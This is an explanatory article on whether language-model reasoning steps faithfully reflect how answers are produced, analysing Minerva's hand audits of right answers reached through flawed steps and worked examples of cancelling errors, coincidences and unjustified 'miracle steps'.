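# Right answers from wrong steps in language-model reasoning: the Minerva mathematics results and what they show about faithfulness

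## Written steps, final answers and faithfulness

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model writes before its final answer. A model calculating how many apples a cafeteria has left may reply with only a number, or it may first write that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 and that 3 plus 6 makes 9. People read these steps to check whether the answer is right and to learn how the model arrived at it. In the second case, they assume that the text describes the computation behind the answer.

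Solutions with a right final answer and a wrong step cast doubt on that assumption. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) presented Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They estimated by hand that about 8% of one version's right answers to competition problems rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning. To interpret such cases, we need to know how the model produces the steps and the answer, and to draw a few distinctions that the word "reasoning" tends to blur.

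### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling sometimes picks a less probable one, so the same question can yield many different solutions.

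Nothing in this procedure separates reasoning from answering. Steps and answer form one sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₘ, and the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

P(steps and answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | question, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The last few factors belong to the answer, and each of them is conditional on the question as well as on the steps.

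The apple problem comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a few worked examples in the prompt will get a large model to write steps. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer, but when the example included its working, the model wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9. Accuracy improved only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. A year earlier, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that writing out a solution first made models at the time less accurate.

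Writing out steps helps a model partly because it lets the model do more steps of computation in sequence. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, sends each token through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass therefore ends whether or not some condition has been met, whereas a model that writes down a partial result and reads it back can take as many steps as the problem needs. Studies of model internals fit this account. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey such studies in *Opening the Black Box* and describe attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier tokens) that pick up interim results from the text and carry them forward, so that the text serves as a memory outside the model.

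Written steps may help simply because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, whatever the token is. The evidence for this is mixed. When Wei and colleagues had their models write a row of dots in place of the steps, the models did about as well as with no steps. Pan and colleagues cite later experiments, on other models and tasks, in which models solved complex problems while writing only filler. At least in those cases, the wording of the steps cannot explain the models' success.

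### Two routes to the answer

When the model reaches the point of writing its answer, the question is still part of its input. It can draw on the steps, on the question, or on both:

```
question ─────► written steps ─────► final answer
    │                                     ▲
    └──────── internal processing ────────┘
```

A model can reach an answer through its written steps, which anyone can read, or through internal processing of the question that doesn't appear in the text. When it answers directly, with no written steps, it uses only the internal route. It can also use both routes at once. In a study of Meta's Llama-2 that Pan and colleagues review, the model worked on the problem straight from the question while also following the written procedure, and the two lines of work converged in the later layers.

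The diagram simplifies where the steps come from. The model's internal processing produces them, so if the model has reached an answer before writing the first step, that answer can shape the steps. The upper route would then lead to a result that the model had already reached by other means.

Much of the literature shows only the upper route, in which the written reasoning leads to the answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the notation r → a for a reasoning path r that leads to an answer a. This notation is adequate for the paper's purpose, which was to combine the answers from many solutions, but it omits an arrow if read as a description of what happens inside the model. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully characterizing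 the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

### Grading by the final answer

Final-answer grading marks a solution right if its last answer matches the reference, regardless of the steps. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their MATH dataset for this kind of grading. It holds 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and every reference solution ends with a boxed answer. Formatting rules (simplified fractions for probabilities, polynomials in decreasing degree) leave few ways to write the same answer, so a program can compare the boxed answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues also used an algebra library that accepts 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal. They counted a solution as correct "independent of the quality of the chain-of-thought preceding it".

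Solutions are graded by their final answers because there are too many for people to read, and the Minerva team had no program that could check informal reasoning. MATH has 5,000 test problems, and in one analysis the team used 256 solutions to each, or 1.28 million in total. Grading by final answer also limits which problems a benchmark can contain. When the same team collected undergraduate science problems from MIT courses, it left out those that asked for a proof because it wanted answers that a program could verify.

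Grading only the final answer misses false positives, which are solutions with the right final answer but wrong or incomplete reasoning. Wei and colleagues checked for these early on by reading 50 right answers that LaMDA, an earlier Google model, had given on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. By the count in their main text, two of the 50 had reached the answer by coincidence. They also read 50 wrong answers, and in 46% of those the steps were almost correct, with only a small slip such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. Final-answer grading is therefore an imperfect measure of reasoning, because it can pass a solution that was right by luck and fail one that was nearly sound.

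### Five solutions to one sum

Suppose we ask a model to add the whole numbers from 1 to 10, which total 55, and sample five solutions.

| Solution | Written steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five pairs (1 + 10, 2 + 9 and so on), each making 11; 5 × 11 = 55 | 55 |
| B | Five pairs, each making 12; 5 × 12 = 55 | 55 |
| C | A running total, with a slip at 36 + 9 = 46 | 56 |
| D | A running total that stops after adding 9 | 45 |
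| E | Ten numbers with an average of 5 | 50 |

Final-answer grading passes A and B. There are two common ways to turn such a batch into a score.

Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k sampled solutions has the right final answer. With all five solutions, pass@5 counts the sum as solved. For smaller k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced an estimator that uses every sample. If c of n solutions are right, then

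pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen solutions are wrong. With n = 5 and c = 2, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, and the 2021 paper showed that this shortcut comes out consistently too low. The estimator has conditions of its own, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large compared with k. Five samples will do only for an illustration. A grader who read the steps and failed B would have c = 1, and pass@2 would drop from 0.7 to 0.4.

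Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the samples. Here 55 has two votes and every other answer has one, so 55 wins. Wang and colleagues, who call the method self-consistency, reasoned that sound solutions tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, the Google model from which Minerva was later built, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The vote depends only on the final answers, so B counts for as much as A. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference, because right and wrong solutions had similar probabilities, so the probabilities could not replace reading the steps.

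False positives distort pass@k more than they distort majority voting. If A also ended at 56, the vote would return 56, which is wrong, but pass@5 would still count the sum as solved because B alone has the right final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave this weakness as one reason for reporting mainly single-sample accuracy and majority votes.

### Soundness, dependence and faithfulness

Steps are sound if they are true and follow from the problem and from one another. Soundness is a property of the text, so anyone who knows the mathematics can check it without access to the model. Nwadike and colleagues call it validity and recommend checking it mechanically wherever the subject allows.

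Causal dependence is how much the final answer changes when someone changes the written steps. To measure it, a researcher has to edit the steps, for instance by putting an error into one line and letting the model continue from there. In experiments of this kind, some answers have stayed the same despite substantial edits.

Faithfulness is how closely the written steps match the computation that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discussed explanations of model decisions in general. Following earlier work, they called an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasoned. They distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argued that human judgements of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility. They imagined a system that highlights random content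 words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model decided. The same caution applies to mathematics. A marker who finds every line of a solution correct knows that it is sound but can't be certain that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies, and wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree.

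Dependence can differ from faithfulness, although Nwadike and colleagues propose it as a working test. If a model's answer is fixed in advance, the model may write steps to suit that answer and then read the answer off them. The answer then depends on the steps, but the steps omit what determined it. A model may also carry out internally the same calculation that it writes down, so that deleting a line does not change the answer even though the line described the calculation accurately. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all existing tests of faithfulness as proxies whose results can vary with the task and the model.

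Soundness and faithfulness vary independently. If the model really did compute 36 + 9 as 46 in solution C and carried the 46 forward, the text is a faithful record of a mistaken calculation. If this sum had appeared so often in the model's training data that its internal processing produced 55 at once, without using the pairs of 11, the derivation in solution A would be sound but unfaithful, because the answer did not come from it.

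| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | The model adds five pairs of 11, writes that down and answers 55 | The model recalls 55 and writes the same five pairs of 11 |
| Unsound steps | The model computes 36 + 9 as 46, writes that down and answers 56 | The model recalls 55 and writes five pairs of 12 |

The two cells in the top row contain the same text, so even a careful reader can't tell them apart. Wrong answers are also hard to use, because it is difficult to distinguish unfaithful reasoning from mistaken reasoning when the answer is wrong. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded them when looking for unfaithful reasoning in mathematics and science problems in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

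Solutions like B are the remaining case. Five 12s are 60, so the steps as written do not lead to 55. Perhaps the model recalled the answer and did not use the pairs to get it. Or perhaps it made one mistake in the pairs and another in the multiplication that happened to cancel the first, in which case the text faithfully records both mistakes. What does a wrong step before a right answer show about the computation?

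## What Minerva's authors found when they read the solutions

Lewkowycz and colleagues had graded Minerva's benchmark solutions by final answer alone, and they wanted to know how many of the right answers had bad reasoning behind them. They read two batches of solutions by hand and found false positive rates of 8% and roughly 30%. The samples were very different, and both rates depend on which flaws the readers excused.

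### The model and its scores

Minerva is a family of three language models that Google announced on 30 June 2022. Each started as a version of PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and was trained further on mostly technical text. Of this text, 47.5% came from web pages containing mathematics, 47.5% from papers on the arXiv preprint server, and 5% from general writing. Dyer and Gur-Ari explained in *Minerva* (2022), Google's announcement, that standard text cleaning often removes the symbols that give a formula its meaning. The team kept these symbols, so the models learned from complete formulas. The models could not use a calculator or other software when solving problems, so they did all the arithmetic in their solutions themselves.

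The team put four worked examples in front of each MATH problem and compared the results with those of PaLM before the extra training:

| Model size | PaLM, one solution | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The single solutions came from greedy decoding. Each vote used 256 sampled solutions per problem, or 64 for the largest model. The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%. Later models have scored far higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 98.2% to 99.2% for the top models on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports that two models scored 100% on the 2026 AIME, a harder American competition.

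The team did most of its reading on the 62-billion-parameter model (62B). It also sorted the smaller 8B model's wrong answers by type of mistake, using 201 problems that the 62B model had solved and the 8B model had not. It found incorrect reasoning in 82 of these solutions and incorrect calculation in 70. Most of the rest involved a misreading of the question or a false fact. Mistakes are harder to notice in a solution that reaches the right answer, because the reader has no wrong answer to prompt a search for them.

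### The first audit: 20 questions per difficulty level

MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. For the first audit, the team picked 100 questions at random, 20 from each level, and read the 62B model's greedy solutions. It then divided the number of false positives at each level by the number of solutions with a correct final answer.

| Level | Published false positive rate | Inferred count | Exact 95% interval |
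|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% |
| 3 | under 5% | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 4 | 15% | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |
| 5 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |

The authors published only the rates. The counts are inferred from the rates, which are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 right answers per level if "under 5%" means none. The team probably drew those 20 questions per level from the ones the model had answered correctly. The model solved 27.6% of MATH, so 100 questions chosen without regard to its answers would have yielded around 30 right ones, with only a few at level 5, and six false positives at that level would have been very unlikely. If the true denominators were smaller (3 of 10 also makes 30%), the rates are even less certain.

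The intervals are wide because each level has only 20 solutions. An interval excludes a true rate only if that rate would produce a count as high as the observed one, or as low, less than 2.5% of the time. Six false positives in 20 are therefore consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 54%. Even at the levels where the readers apparently found none, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

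Lewkowycz and colleagues concluded that the false positive rate is low overall but increases with difficulty. The differences between neighbouring levels are too small to support an increase at every step, but the contrast between levels 1 and 5 is better evidence. If six false positives fell at random among the 40 solutions at those two levels, all six would land at level 5 only about 1% of the time. So the hardest problems very probably have a higher rate than the easiest, though the audit cannot show how much higher.

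The plain average of the five rates is 11%, counting "under 5%" as zero. The published average is 8% because the authors weighted each level by how often the model answered correctly there:

average rate = (p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p₅f₅) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅)

Here f is the false positive rate at a level and p is the share of that level's problems with a right final answer. If the model solved 50%, 40%, 30%, 25% and 15% of the problems at levels 1 to 5 (invented numbers), the numerator would be 0.40 × 10% + 0.25 × 15% + 0.15 × 30%, or 12.25%. Dividing by 1.6, the sum of the five shares, gives about 8%. Level 5 has the highest false positive rate but contributes few right answers, so it raises the average only a little. A model with the same false positive rate as this one at each level, but more success on hard problems, would have a higher average.

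The 8% is a share of right answers, so it is a small share of all problems. Removing 8% of the 62B model's right answers would lower its single-solution score from 27.6% to about 25.4%. In the announcement, Dyer and Gur-Ari put the rate at "less than 8%", which is more precise than the sample allows. The inferred counts total 11 false positives in 100 right answers, which is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 19%, before any weighting.

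The paper credits eleven of its fourteen authors with analysing the results, which included identifying false positives. The people who judged the solutions had therefore helped to build the model, and they report no second reading by outsiders. They also give no rule for small slips in this first audit. They defined a false positive as a right answer with "incomplete or incorrect" reasoning, and a strict reader could apply those words to many solutions that a lenient one would pass.

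### The second audit: right answers that lost the vote

For the second audit, the authors chose problems where they expected the most false positives. With 256 samples per problem, the 62B model produced at least one right answer for 84.5% of MATH problems, while its majority vote was right on about 43%. On about 2,000 problems, the model reached the right answer at least once but a wrong answer won the vote. On 270 of these, only one of the 256 solutions ended in the right answer. The authors read 25 of those 270 solutions and sorted them into five categories.

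| Category | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a diagram, false positive | 2 | 8% |
| Wrong method, right answer | 4 | 16% |
| Right method with a minor mistake | 4 | 16% |
| Correct, but with steps unexplained | 4 | 16% |
| Correct | 11 | 44% |

For problems with diagrams, MATH supplies drawing code, and the model had to work out from the code what the picture looked like. In both solutions in this category, it failed to do so but still gave the right answer.

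The authors counted the first three categories as false positives. These contain 10 of the 25 solutions, or 40%, but the paper gives the rate as "roughly 30%" without explaining the difference. The authors may have excluded the diagram problems, which would leave 8 false positives in 25, or 32%. The difference matters little statistically in such a small sample, since 10 in 25 could come from a true rate anywhere between about 21% and 61%.

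The treatment of unexplained steps has a larger effect on the rate. The authors counted the four solutions with such steps as correct, though they noted that a proper marking scheme would take off points. Their definition of a false positive includes incomplete reasoning, so these four could count as false positives, which would raise the rate from 40% to 56%. One of the solutions they print to illustrate this category looks misplaced, because the model relied on the false rule that the sum of two arcsines is the arcsine of the sum. Moving only this solution to the wrong-method category would raise the rate to 44%.

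*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts a solution as a false positive if it skips essential steps, but annotators may disregard a minor error that doesn't affect the answer. The Minerva team did nearly the opposite, excusing missing explanations and counting minor mistakes. Under the later rule, the 25 solutions might again give a rate of 40%, but four of the ten false positives would be different, so two audits can report the same rate and disagree about which solutions are unsound.

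### Correcting pass@256

The authors used both rates to estimate how many problems the model had solved with good reasoning at least once. They started from the 43% of problems that the majority vote got right and kept 92% of them, on the assumption that the 8% rate from the first audit applied. Of the further 41% that only pass@256 counted as solved, they kept 70%:

0.43 × 0.92 + 0.41 × 0.70 = 0.396 + 0.287 ≈ 0.68

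This agrees with the main text, where the authors estimate the corrected pass@256 at more than 68%. In the appendix they write out the same calculation but get 65%. A false positive rate of 40% in the second group would give 64%, or 65% with some intermediate rounding. The lower figure may therefore come from an earlier version in which the authors counted all three categories, though they don't confirm this.

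The same calculation shows how far the result depends on the rule for counting:

| What counts as a false positive in the second audit | Rate | Corrected pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method only | 16% | 74% |
| Wrong method and diagram problems | 24% | 71% |
| The authors' estimate | about 30% | 68% |
| All three categories that the authors labelled false positives | 40% | 64% |
| Those three and unexplained steps | 56% | 58% |

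Lewkowycz and colleagues present their figure as a minimum. They measured the second false-positive rate on problems where only one solution reached the right answer, then applied it to all the problems where the right answer had lost the vote. But 90% of the problems that the model answered correctly at least once had more than one solution with the right answer, and an answer that recurs is less likely to have been reached by chance. Pass@k also requires only one sound solution per problem. If three solutions reached the right answer and each had an independent 30% chance of being a false positive, all three would be false positives only 2.7% of the time. Solutions from one model are not independent, so the real chance is higher, but it should still be below 30%.

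However, the corrected score could be lower than 68%. The authors measured the 8% rate on greedy solutions and assumed it held for the winners of the vote. Their second rate comes from only 25 solutions. If the true rate were 61%, the upper end of the interval for 10 in 25, the corrected score would fall to about 56%.

Even that would be well above the 43% that the model got right by majority vote, so the model could sometimes write a sound solution to a problem on which most of its attempts reached other answers. In the second audit, the authors judged the reasoning fully correct for 11 of the 25 right answers that came up only once in 256 attempts, so such answers are suspect but not necessarily luck.

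### Had the model seen the problems before?

Minerva's authors made three checks on the 62B model and found little evidence that memorization accounted for its performance. Memorization could explain false positives, because a model that remembered a problem from its training could give the right answer whatever steps it wrote. It would also mean that the benchmark scores overstated the model's ability.

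Minerva's authors first searched the mathematical web pages in the training text for 100 problems the model had answered correctly. They chose those on which its vote had been most nearly unanimous, reasoning that it was most likely to have memorized these. They compared the problems and their reference solutions with the web pages using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and then read the closest matches (250 according to the main text, 500 according to the appendix). Many matches came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. The authors acknowledge that some MATH problems can be found on the web, and conclude that these did not get through their data collection. They did not search the scientific papers in the training text or the much larger body of text on which Google had first trained PaLM.

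In the second check, the authors rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved by majority vote. Some versions changed a detail of the wording, such as the kind of shot a basketball player was practising. Others changed the numbers, and therefore the answer. The authors sampled 64 solutions to each version and compared the accuracies. The model was not clearly more accurate on the original problems than on either kind of rewrite. Changing the numbers is the stronger test, because a model that had only memorised the old answer would get the new problem wrong.

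The Minerva paper also tests larger changes of wording, alone and together with new numbers, and reports that accuracy fell somewhat. It does not treat this as clear evidence of memorization, since a thorough rewrite can make a problem harder in itself. That explanation is reasonable, but a model that relied on familiar wording would show the same drop, so the result cannot distinguish between the two.

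The third check compared the model's solutions with the reference solutions in MATH. Out of 5,000 test problems, 160 had at least one sampled solution with a BLEU score of 80 or more. These solutions tended to be short, and two people working separately might well write the same short calculation. The authors then removed every solution whose similarity to the reference was above a set limit and took the majority vote again. Accuracy held up even when they lowered the limit a long way, so copies of the reference solutions cannot have produced most of the score.

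Together, the checks make it unlikely that Minerva got its MATH score by reproducing solutions it had seen. They are much less informative about false positives. A model that recalls only the answer and makes up new steps will write a solution that looks nothing like the reference, so the third check would not detect it. Changing the numbers could detect it, but the authors did this with only 20 problems. If the 8% rate applied to them, one or two of the original solutions would have been false positives. The search of the training text covered the problems that the model answered most consistently, which are probably not the ones it got right by a wrong method.

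Instead of recalling a stored answer, the model might estimate the result from the question, or do part of the calculation internally without writing it down. Either could produce a right answer that the steps do not support, even on a problem entirely new to the model, so none of the three checks tests for these possibilities.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that the model ignores

Minerva's authors came closest to discussing faithfulness when they described the four solutions with a right method and a minor mistake. They could not tell whether the model had made two mistakes that cancelled out or had ignored its own mistake and worked from the correct parts of the reasoning.

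If two mistakes cancelled, the steps could be a faithful record of a bad calculation, and the answer would depend on both errors. If the model ignored its mistake and worked from correct earlier lines, the false line didn't contribute to the answer, although the lines around it may have.

A third possibility, which the paper does not mention, is that the model may have worked out the answer internally from the question and used none of the written steps. If a reader looks for a second mistake that would cancel the first and finds none, cancellation becomes less likely. But the other two explanations remain, and the written solution may be the same under both.

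The audits measure soundness, so their rates cannot be used as rates of unfaithfulness. Some of the 8% may have been faithful records of mistakes that cancelled out. Among the other 92%, where the readers found nothing wrong, the model may sometimes have reached the answer by one method and written down another. The true rate of unfaithful solutions could therefore be lower or higher than 8%. Only a test of causal dependence could show whether the model had used a particular false line.

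## How steps and answer come apart: worked cases

Lewkowycz and colleagues printed several solutions from their second audit in full, all chosen from problems where Minerva 62B reached the right answer in only one of 256 attempts. If the model had firmly memorized an answer, it would probably have given it more than once. An accident that happens once in a few hundred tries, however, could easily occur in 256 attempts. These solutions are therefore more likely than most to be lucky calculations, although a weakly memorized answer could also appear only once.

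### Errors that cancel

One problem describes two positive numbers with an arithmetic mean of 2700 and a harmonic mean of 75, and asks for their geometric mean. If the numbers are a and b, the arithmetic mean is (a + b)/2 and the harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b). Multiplying these gives ab, so the geometric mean, √(ab), is √(2700 × 75) = 450. Minerva found this expression correctly and then simplified it:

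```
√(ab) = √(2700 × 75)
√(ab) = √((30 × 30)(75))
√(ab) = √((30 × 30)(5 × 15))
√(ab) = 30 × 15
√(ab) = 450
```

The second line is wrong because 30 × 30 is 900. The missing 3 makes the expression too small by a factor of √3, and the second and third lines both equal about 260. In the fourth line, the model took the square root of 5 × 15 to be 15. The true root is about 8.66, so this error multiplies the expression by √3 and cancels the first one.

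Two unrelated errors would rarely cancel exactly, so a single cause is more plausible. The product 2700 × 75 equals 900 × 225, and 225 is 15 × 15. The simplification would be correct if the second line had 225 instead of 75 and the third had 15 × 15 instead of 5 × 15. The model may have used the right factors internally and written the wrong ones, in which case the false lines contributed nothing to the answer. It may have taken the root of 5 × 15 to be 15, which would make the text a faithful record of two mistakes. Or it may have had the answer, 450, before it began to simplify. The written solution is consistent with all three explanations.

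Minerva made a similar slip on a question from Poland's national mathematics exam, which asks for the value of (2√8 − 3√2)². The model rewrote 2√8 as 2√2 × 2√2, which equals 8, then replaced this with 4√2, the correct value of 2√8, and reached the right answer, 2. Had it continued from the false expression, it would have got about 14.1, and 14 was one of the four options. So the answer follows from the original expression, not from the incorrect step. The Minerva paper prints this solution without mentioning the slip.

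### A false rule that suits the problem

Another problem asks for the value of sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4), where arcsin 0.4 is the angle whose sine is 0.4. Minerva added and subtracted the numbers inside the arcsines, as if arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5 were arcsin 0.9. This gave factors of 0.9 and 0.1, whose product is 0.09. The true factors are about 0.805 and 0.112, but their product is also exactly 0.09.

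An identity explains the agreement. For any two angles x and y,

sin(y + x) × sin(y − x) = sin²y − sin²x = (sin y + sin x) × (sin y − sin x)

Minerva calculated the expression on the right. The rule it used gives the wrong value for each factor but the right product, and would do so for any other pair of numbers in place of 0.4 and 0.5. Changing the numbers was the stronger of the paper's tests for memorization, but it could not have exposed this mistake.

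The authors classified the solution as a right answer with unexplained steps, and a quick reader could take it for an abbreviated use of the identity. That may even be how the model reached the answer. It may have learned from similar problems that the product equals (0.5 + 0.4)(0.5 − 0.4), and then written a bad justification. But the false rule also gives 0.09 with no missing steps, so the solution could equally be a faithful record of a false method.

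Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a comparable case in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They had trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. In the problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2 and reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of these steps it is at (−7, −1), and the model had to find where it started.

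The model undid the three parts of the process in the right order, but it counted each part as a whole application, so it stopped after two full reversals instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because applying the process twice returns any point to where it started, so any even number of reversals gives the same result. The model never mentioned this property. The same miscount would also give the right answer for nine applications, or any other multiple of three, but not for four. Each written step follows from the one before, so the steps could have produced the answer on their own, though a hidden source remains possible.

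### Coincidence

The wrong methods above give the right answer for a whole family of problems. Others give it only for the particular numbers in the question. This happens in a problem that asks how many integers in the list 25, 26, 27, …, 250 are not perfect cubes. The list has 226 integers and contains four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222.

Minerva wrote that the first perfect cube in the list was 25³, or 15,625, and the last was 250³, or 15,625,000. Neither number is in the list. It then gave their base-10 logarithms as 4 and 7 (they are about 4.19 and 7.19) and concluded that there were 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 perfect cubes between them. There are actually 226, counting both ends, one for each integer from 25 to 250. Minerva then calculated the length of the list correctly and subtracted 4 to get 222.

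The irrelevant calculation produced the correct number. Small whole numbers like 4 are easy to hit by accident, so luck is a reasonable explanation. But the model could also have had the answer, 4 or 222, first and written a calculation to fit it. Testing the model on a different list would help to distinguish these explanations. For the integers from 30 to 300, the same method again gives four cubes, but there are only three. If the model wrote out the same method for that list and still answered three, the method could not be the source of its answer.

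In the cactus problem, Arnold waters his plants every 9 days and feeds them every 60. He did both last Tuesday, and the question asks on which day of the week he will next do both. The least common multiple of 9 and 60 is 180, and 180 days after a Tuesday is a Sunday. Minerva's solution went as follows:

1. The least common multiple is 90. This is wrong, since 90 is not a multiple of 60.
2. The next time is in 90 − 7 = 83 days.
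3. This is 12 days after the next Tuesday.
4. The day is therefore a Sunday.

The fourth step follows from the third, because 12 days after a Tuesday is a Sunday, but nothing justifies the 12. Ninety days after a Tuesday is a Monday, so the model's false multiple should have led to the wrong day. The model may have mistaken the number of whole weeks in 90 days, which is 12, for a number of days.

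The model reached the right weekday only once in 256 attempts. Random guesses, which are right one time in seven, would have reached it about 37 times, so the model's attempts must have clustered on other days. This is evidence against the idea that the model knew the answer, and makes a rare accident the more likely explanation. We can't tell from this whether the accident happened in the written steps or elsewhere.

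### Errors that leave the answer unchanged

Some mistakes do not change the answer because the question does not depend on the part that went wrong. One problem shows an arrangement of numbers in which row 1 holds a single 1, row 2 holds two 2s, and so on to row 5, and asks for the 30th number. Minerva continued the list one number at a time but gave every new row five entries. It put the 6s at positions 16 to 20, the 7s at 21 to 25 and the 8s at 26 to 30, so it still reached the correct answer, 8.

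In the correct arrangement there are six 6s and seven 7s, and the 8s run from position 29 to 36. The 30th number is 8 in both versions. The false count barely reaches the right answer, since it would make the 31st number a 9.

The Minerva paper classifies this solution, like the geometric mean one, as a right method with a minor mistake. It seems the model could have ignored the wrong lines in the geometric mean solution, but here it seems to have counted to the 30th place and made a mistake that didn't change the answer. The simplest explanation is that the steps faithfully record a faulty count, although the solution would look the same if the model had reached 8 directly, without using the list.

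A diagram problem is harder to interpret. The diagram, given as drawing code, shows a right angle and an arc covering the rest of the circle, and the question asks for the size of the marked angle. Minerva subtracted 90° from 360° to get 270°, which is correct. It then described 270° as the angle of a sector, introduced a triangle that is not in the diagram, calculated its angle as 180° − 90° − 90° = 0°, and added this to the 270°, leaving the answer unchanged.

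The invented triangle didn't affect the answer because its angle came out as zero. The model could have found the answer by subtracting 90 from 360, both of which appear in the drawing code, without working out what the picture looked like. It may then have added the triangle to fill out an answer it already had. Or it may have relied on the triangle and reached the right answer only because the angle happened to be zero.

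### Six types of false positive

To build a list of error types that would cover such cases, Mang and colleagues used an automated search to propose types, which experts then reviewed. Four annotators read the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to problems from MATH-500, two American competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) and OlympiadBench. They left out one problem that needed a diagram and four that were too hard for them or had solutions they could not interpret with confidence.

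| Type | Illustration | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it even for every n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | It divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
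| Unverified assumptions | It assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which is true but unproven | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, it writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |

The counts add up to 131, but this may exceed the number of solutions, since one solution can contain several types.

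Mang and colleagues later defined the types in more detail in their instructions to an automatic judge. They describe a coincidence that arises from how competitions ask for answers. If a probability is m/n, the question may ask for m + n, so that the answer is a whole number. A model that wrongly calculates the probability as 9/20 then gives 29, which is also the answer from the correct probability, 7/22. Programs can easily grade these whole-number answers, but they will accept some that come from wrong fractions.

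The same instructions group errors that cancel out with errors that the answer doesn't depend on, under the category "outcome irrelevance". This makes sense for grading, because the answer is right in both cases. But the difference matters for faithfulness, because the answer does depend on errors that cancel out. Lewkowycz and colleagues could not tell cancelled mistakes from ignored ones, and this category doesn't separate them either.

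### Miracle steps

A miracle step is a jump to a correct expression that nothing before it in the solution justifies. In an example from the judge's instructions, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next line writes x = 73, which is correct. The model cannot have got 73 from the equation, and the text doesn't show whether it recalled the number, calculated it internally or guessed.

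The miracle step that Mang and colleagues print in full is less clear-cut. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy, for every n, an equation in which each function is applied repeatedly, with the number of times set by the value of the other. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model first tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n. Both failed at n = 1. It then substituted the correct pair under the heading of a different approach, with no explanation of where it came from.

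Mang and colleagues call this a miracle step, but it could also be a reasonable guess. The model was trying simple functions in turn, and f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 are among the simplest. Recalling the answer would have produced the same text. The model then checked the pair only at n = 1 and accepted it for every n, which is inductive overgeneralization.

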